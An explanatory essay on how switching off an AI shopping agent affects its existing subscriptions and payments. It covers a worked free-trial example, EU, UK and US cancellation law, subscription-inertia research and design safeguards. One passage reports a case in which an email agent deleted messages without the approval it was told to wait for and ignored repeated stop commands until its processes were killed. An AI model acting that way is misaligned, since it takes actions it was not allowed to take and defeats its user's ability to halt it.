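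Ending the supply contract removes the agent but can make its remaining purchases and subscriptions harder to manage. If the supplier deletes the household's data, it may also delete the only list of what the agent signed up for.

### The streaming trial, day by day

Suppose the agent starts a 14-day free trial of a streaming service on 1 June. It enters the household's card details and accepts the terms. The total at checkout is €0, but from 15 June the service will charge €12 a month.

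On 10 June the household deletes the agent's app and closes its account with the supplier. The streaming service doesn't learn of this. It still has a valid contract with the household and can charge the card without the agent.

The first €12 payment goes out on 15 June. If nobody notices, seven payments, totalling €84, will have gone out by the end of the year.

At least two businesses may have held the card details on 10 June. The agent's supplier may have kept them in its wallet, and the household can ask the supplier to delete them. The streaming service, or the company that processes its payments, has its own copy or a token that stands for the card. Deleting the wallet's copy doesn't necessarily affect that token.

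The household has to cancel the subscription itself, since it is the service's customer and the agent can no longer log in. If the agent opened the account with its own password or email address, the household may have trouble logging in too. The agent might also have filed the service's reminders in a folder where the household could miss them.

The household can cancel between 10 and 14 June, before the first charge. The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal lasts until the end of 15 June, unless the agent gave it up to get immediate access.

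Blocking the payment is a weaker remedy because it doesn't end the contract, and the provider could still claim the money. EU payment law lets customers withdraw their consent to a series of payments, after which any further charge is unauthorised. In the United States, customers can stop a recurring debit from a bank account by telling the bank at least three business days beforehand. For a debit due on Monday 15 June 2026, the last day to do so was Wednesday 10 June. Replacing the card may not block the payment, because Visa and Mastercard run services that pass new card details to merchants.

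If the agent paid with a token that worked only once, the charge on 15 June might fail, and the service would probably then suspend the account. That would be a good result for the household, but it would depend on luck and on the service's terms.

### How stopping works in current agents

Stopping a task is usually easy when the user is watching. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, let users interrupt it or take over its browser at any time. Users revoked its access with a separate control, which deleted its browsing data and logged it out of websites. Meta's Muse keeps working in the background after the user closes the app.

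The researcher in Yan's example, whose agent began deleting emails without her approval, was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. This happened in February 2026, after she connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through a messaging app. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed.

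Willison (2026) describes the screenshots Yue posted. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop again. The agent kept issuing commands to delete old messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

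Yue said her inbox was too big. Her instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long session so that the AI model can keep working, and the instruction was lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that, as a precaution, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files.

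Compaction explains why the agent lost the original instruction, but not why it did not act on four new messages. The software may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have processed them and continued anyway.

Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" them. Either way, a shopping agent could buy several things in three minutes, and the money spent on a non-refundable ticket can be harder to recover than a deleted email.

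This is one case, involving an agent that its owner ran at home. But it shows that a stop command, like a spending limit, is more reliable when ordinary software enforces it, by ending the agent's process or refusing its payments.

Yue could get to the computer her agent was running on, but most shopping agents run on their supplier's servers, so the household depends on the supplier's stop button. Freezing the card in the banking app is probably the best backup. It works even if the agent doesn't respond, but it also blocks everything else the household pays for with that card.

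### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

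The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, law enforcement, deciding who gets credit, and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not ordinary shopping agents. An agent that compares insurance offers for a household doesn't set the price, so it would probably fall outside the rule. If it also assessed whether its user could afford to pay in instalments, that assessment could count as credit scoring and bring the agent within the rule.

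Even then, a stop button would not cancel contracts the system has already made. The idea of a safe state is still useful for shopping agents, because halfway through a purchase is rarely the safest time to stop. An agent stopped after booking a hotel but before booking the flight should tell the household the deadline for cancelling the room.

The European Law Institute's proposed right to suspend or disconnect the agent would fill the gap for consumers, but it is not law either. For now, a household that wants to end its subscriptions has to rely mainly on cancellation law.

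### Cancellation law in the EU

EU law does not yet have a single set of rules for ending subscriptions. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explains that traders must tell consumers at the start how long a contract lasts, whether it renews and how to end it. Making an online subscription unreasonably difficult to cancel may also be an unfair commercial practice.

National rules add to this. According to ECC-Net, the network of European consumer centres, Germany and France require a clear cancel button on websites that sell subscriptions. French traders must also warn customers between one and three months before a contract renews, and Italian traders must do so at least 30 days before. Traders can't give 30 days' warning before the end of a 14-day trial.

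These buttons help a household that knows it has a subscription. In the example, perhaps nobody in the household knows, because the agent signed up for it and the total was €0.

Article 20 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require a trader to remind the customer before a free trial becomes a paid contract and to obtain the customer's active acceptance (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). This is close to what DECO had asked for. If the household switched off its agent on 10 June and nobody accepted the paid contract, the service couldn't charge the household on 15 June.

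Other subscription rules in the European Commission's proposal include a termination button, reminders before renewals and a right to reach a human. MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business* lists a related ban on making it disproportionately complicated to refuse, withdraw or change a choice. For example, under this ban, a service that lets people sign up in one minute could not make them phone an office to cancel.

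The protection is much stronger for trials than for subscriptions that already cost money. A trial ends if the user doesn't respond, while a paid subscription continues after a renewal reminder unless the user cancels it. A household that switches off its agent in September would still have to cancel any subscription it has been paying for since spring.

It is also unclear whether an agent could give the active acceptance. Suppose the household only suspends the agent, and resumes it on 13 June. The agent receives the reminder and, following an earlier instruction to keep the family supplied with films, clicks to accept. If the law attributes that click to the household, the household loses the safeguard without anyone having read the reminder. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the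 proposal protects people well where AI agents are involved. One solution would be for agents to pass on every such reminder and wait for the household to agree, even if they may otherwise buy without asking.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission estimates that the package would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Bergmann's *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (2026), but this figure covers all the package's measures, not only those on subscriptions. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

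### Cancellation law in the UK and the United States

The UK passed similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, but the government has delayed their start from spring 2026 to spring 2027. Traders will have to send a reminder before a free trial becomes paid, and further reminders at least every six months for most continuing subscriptions. They will also have to let customers who signed up online cancel online, without unnecessary steps.

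Unlike the EU proposal, the UK regime lets the trial become a paid subscription if the customer does nothing. The customer then has a new 14-day cooling-off period in which to cancel. A household that first learns of the subscription from its bank statement on 16 June could still cancel in time, but one that checks its statements every three months would be too late.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024 that would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. In early 2026, the FTC began work on a new rule.

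An older statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, still applies. It requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly before they take payment details, obtain the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case brought under the Act over how it enrolled people in Prime and how hard it made cancelling.

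Neither the old statute nor the rule that the court struck down would have required that the household be reminded before 15 June. The FTC had proposed requiring yearly reminders but dropped this from the final rule. Some states require more. California, for example, requires a yearly reminder, as well as a notice before the end of certain free trials longer than 31 days.

An agent makes it harder to judge whether the household gave informed consent, as it does with the EU's order button. If the agent never passed on the terms to the household, the household may have trouble arguing that the streaming service hid anything, and might do better to complain to the agent's supplier.

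| Rules | What happens if nobody acts after 10 June |
|---|---|
| Current EU law | The service charges €12 on 15 June |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The service sends a reminder and can't charge without acceptance |
| Planned UK regime | The service sends a reminder and charges, and the customer then has 14 days to cancel |
| US federal law | The service charges, if it disclosed the terms and obtained consent |

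### How many people fail to cancel

All the rules except Article 20 depend on someone in the household acting, and many people don't. In the consumer survey for the Commission's Fitness Check, 33% of participants had started a free trial in the previous year, according to Freshfields. The survey also found that free trials often turned into paid subscriptions automatically for 29% of consumers. Some of them may have wanted the subscription, so the figure doesn't measure how many paid by mistake.

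Payment cards provide better evidence. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used data from a large card network to study ten subscription services. When a card expires or goes missing, the subscriber has to give the service new details to keep the subscription, so for one month, doing nothing ends it instead of continuing it.

In an interview, *The subscription trap and the cost of consumer inertia*, Klopack says the cancellation rate in those months was about four times the normal one. To see how this could happen, suppose 16 of every 100 subscribers no longer want a service, but only a quarter of them get round to cancelling in a given month. Four would cancel in a normal month, but all 16 would leave in a month when everyone had to renew actively.

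Most people who lose a subscription this way probably did not want to keep it, though some may have wanted to and forgotten to update their card. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, includes a graph of customers whose cards were replaced 12 months after they subscribed. The share who remained subscribed fell at that point and then continued its earlier gradual decline, reaching about 35% after two years. If most had lapsed by accident, many would probably have come back and the share would have recovered.

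Einav and colleagues then estimated how much money sellers make from customers who don't get round to cancelling. They used two models, one in which people don't think about the subscription and one in which cancelling takes too much effort. On average across the services, these obstacles roughly doubled sellers' revenue. In the paper's 2023 version, the increase ranged from 14% to more than 200%. The estimates hold the number of initial sign-ups fixed, so they don't show what would happen if sellers responded by raising prices or offering fewer free trials.

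In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Strulov-Shlain argues that most subscribers would not sign up again if the service suddenly cancelled their subscription, but that the right response depends on why they don't cancel. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten, but does less for someone who remembers and dreads a long phone call. That person needs an easier way to cancel.

None of these subscribers had an AI agent. A good agent could reduce both problems by, for example, cancelling a video subscription that nobody in the household has used for two months. But a household that relies on an agent has even less reason to keep track of its own subscriptions. Once it switches the agent off, nobody is keeping track, and the household may be more likely to pay for something it has forgotten than a person who signed up for everything personally.

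### A list, a cancellation or an automatic end

#### A list of everything the agent manages

The simplest safeguard is to give the household a list of its recurring obligations before the agent shuts down. Each entry should include the trader, the price, the next charge, the last day to cancel, who holds the card details, the login and a link to the cancellation page. For the streaming trial, the entry on 10 June would include "€12 on 15 June, cancel by 14 June".

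The supplier should send the list by email or as a file, so that the user still has it after the account closes. Requiring this of every supplier would be sensible, because it costs little and can't accidentally end a purchase or subscription.

However, the agent can only list the subscriptions it recognises, so the trial may be missing if the agent recorded it as a finished €0 purchase. The household could spot some omissions in its bank's list of regular card payments, but the trial will have no payment to list before 15 June.

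The larger problem with a list is that the household still has to do the cancelling. Someone who receives 12 entries may cancel the two most expensive and put off the rest, and the card study suggests that this delay can cost them money.

#### Cancellation by the agent before it shuts down

The agent could instead offer to cancel each subscription while it still has access. The household ticks what it wants to keep, and the agent cancels the rest and collects the confirmations. The supplier revokes the agent's access and closes the account only after these steps, because an agent without access can't cancel anything.

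An agent can cancel subscriptions only if traders cooperate. Amazon and other shops that block outside agents could prevent them from cancelling as well as buying. A trader might also want proof that the customer wishes to leave. Busch's idea of a "withdrawal API" could have a counterpart for cancellation. Until one exists, the agent should tell the household which cancellations failed.

It is also a bad method in an emergency. Yue would probably not have wanted OpenClaw to spend another ten minutes settling her affairs before it stopped. A household whose agent is making strange purchases needs to stop it at once and deal with the subscriptions later. Agents therefore need both an immediate stop, which blocks new purchases and payments, and a separate orderly closure, which deals with existing contracts. After an immediate stop, the supplier's staff or ordinary software could handle the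 closure.

#### Automatic lapse

A stricter rule would end every recurring contract when the user switches off the agent, unless the user chooses to keep that contract. This would protect people who do nothing, much as a replaced card does. But the streaming service wouldn't know the agent is off unless someone told it, and it would be unfair to make the service refund months of charges because of an event it could not see.

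For free trials, the agent could achieve the same result earlier. Many services let customers cancel on the first day and keep their access until the trial ends. An agent could sign up on 1 June, cancel the renewal a minute later and ask the household around 14 June whether it wants to subscribe. If the household has switched the agent off by then, the trial ends without a charge. Some services end the trial as soon as the customer cancels, and for those the agent could ask the household before signing up.

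A lapse is a good default for other contracts when it does less harm on average than letting them continue. Let *u* be the chance that the household no longer wants the contract, *C* the harm if an unwanted contract continues, and *E* the harm if a wanted one ends. A lapse is better when *u* × *C* is greater than (1 − *u*) × *E*.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the household doesn't want the streaming service, which would cost €84 by the end of the year. If the household does want it, signing up again would take effort worth €2. Continuing the subscription then has an expected cost of €33.60, compared with €1.20 for letting it lapse.

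There may be a 5% chance that the household no longer needs its car insurance, in which case continuing it would waste €300. If the household does need it, a lapse brings, say, a one-in-200 chance of a €20,000 accident before anyone notices. The expected cost is €15 for continuing the insurance and €95 for letting it lapse. The household might also be breaking the law by driving uninsured.

### Insurance, medicine and products that need their agent

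Important contracts can end by accident even if no rule makes them lapse automatically. If an agent pays for home insurance every month from its own wallet, removing the card may make the next payment fail. The insurer might then send a warning to an inbox that the agent used to read, and eventually end the policy. Revoking payment access can also leave an unwanted subscription running.

Medicine deliveries carry a similar risk. A patient who has received inhalers automatically for a year may not notice that the orders have stopped until the last one is empty. Unlike someone who misses a film, the patient may not be able to fix the problem in time.

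The supplier should therefore hand over insurance, medicine, energy and phone contracts before the agent shuts down, by asking the household to confirm who will pay and order in future. If the household doesn't answer, the contracts should continue, with the card kept for those payments alone and a reminder sent before each one. The agent will then not be completely off for a while. The supplier should say so plainly and set an end date for the arrangement, or some households will discover months later that the supplier still holds their card.

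A supplier could abuse such an exception by classing its own products as essential. It would be safer for legislators or a regulator to draw up a short list of essential products. The household should also be able to override the exception and end all purchases and subscriptions at once, since some people switch off an agent because they no longer trust it with their money.

When an agent is built into a product, switching it off may disable something the household has bought. HP's Instant Ink service is an early example. The printer reports how much ink is left, and HP sends new cartridges before it runs out. When a customer cancels, the cartridges from the service stop working at the end of the billing period, even if they still contain ink. The printer can still use cartridges bought separately.

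A company can reasonably stop supplying ink to someone who has stopped paying for it, but it is harder to justify disabling a product's ordinary functions because its owner no longer wants it to place orders. Someone who switches off a coffee machine's ordering agent should still be able to buy pods in a shop and make coffee. If that isn't possible, the manufacturer should say so clearly before the sale, since the owner can't realistically switch the agent off afterwards.
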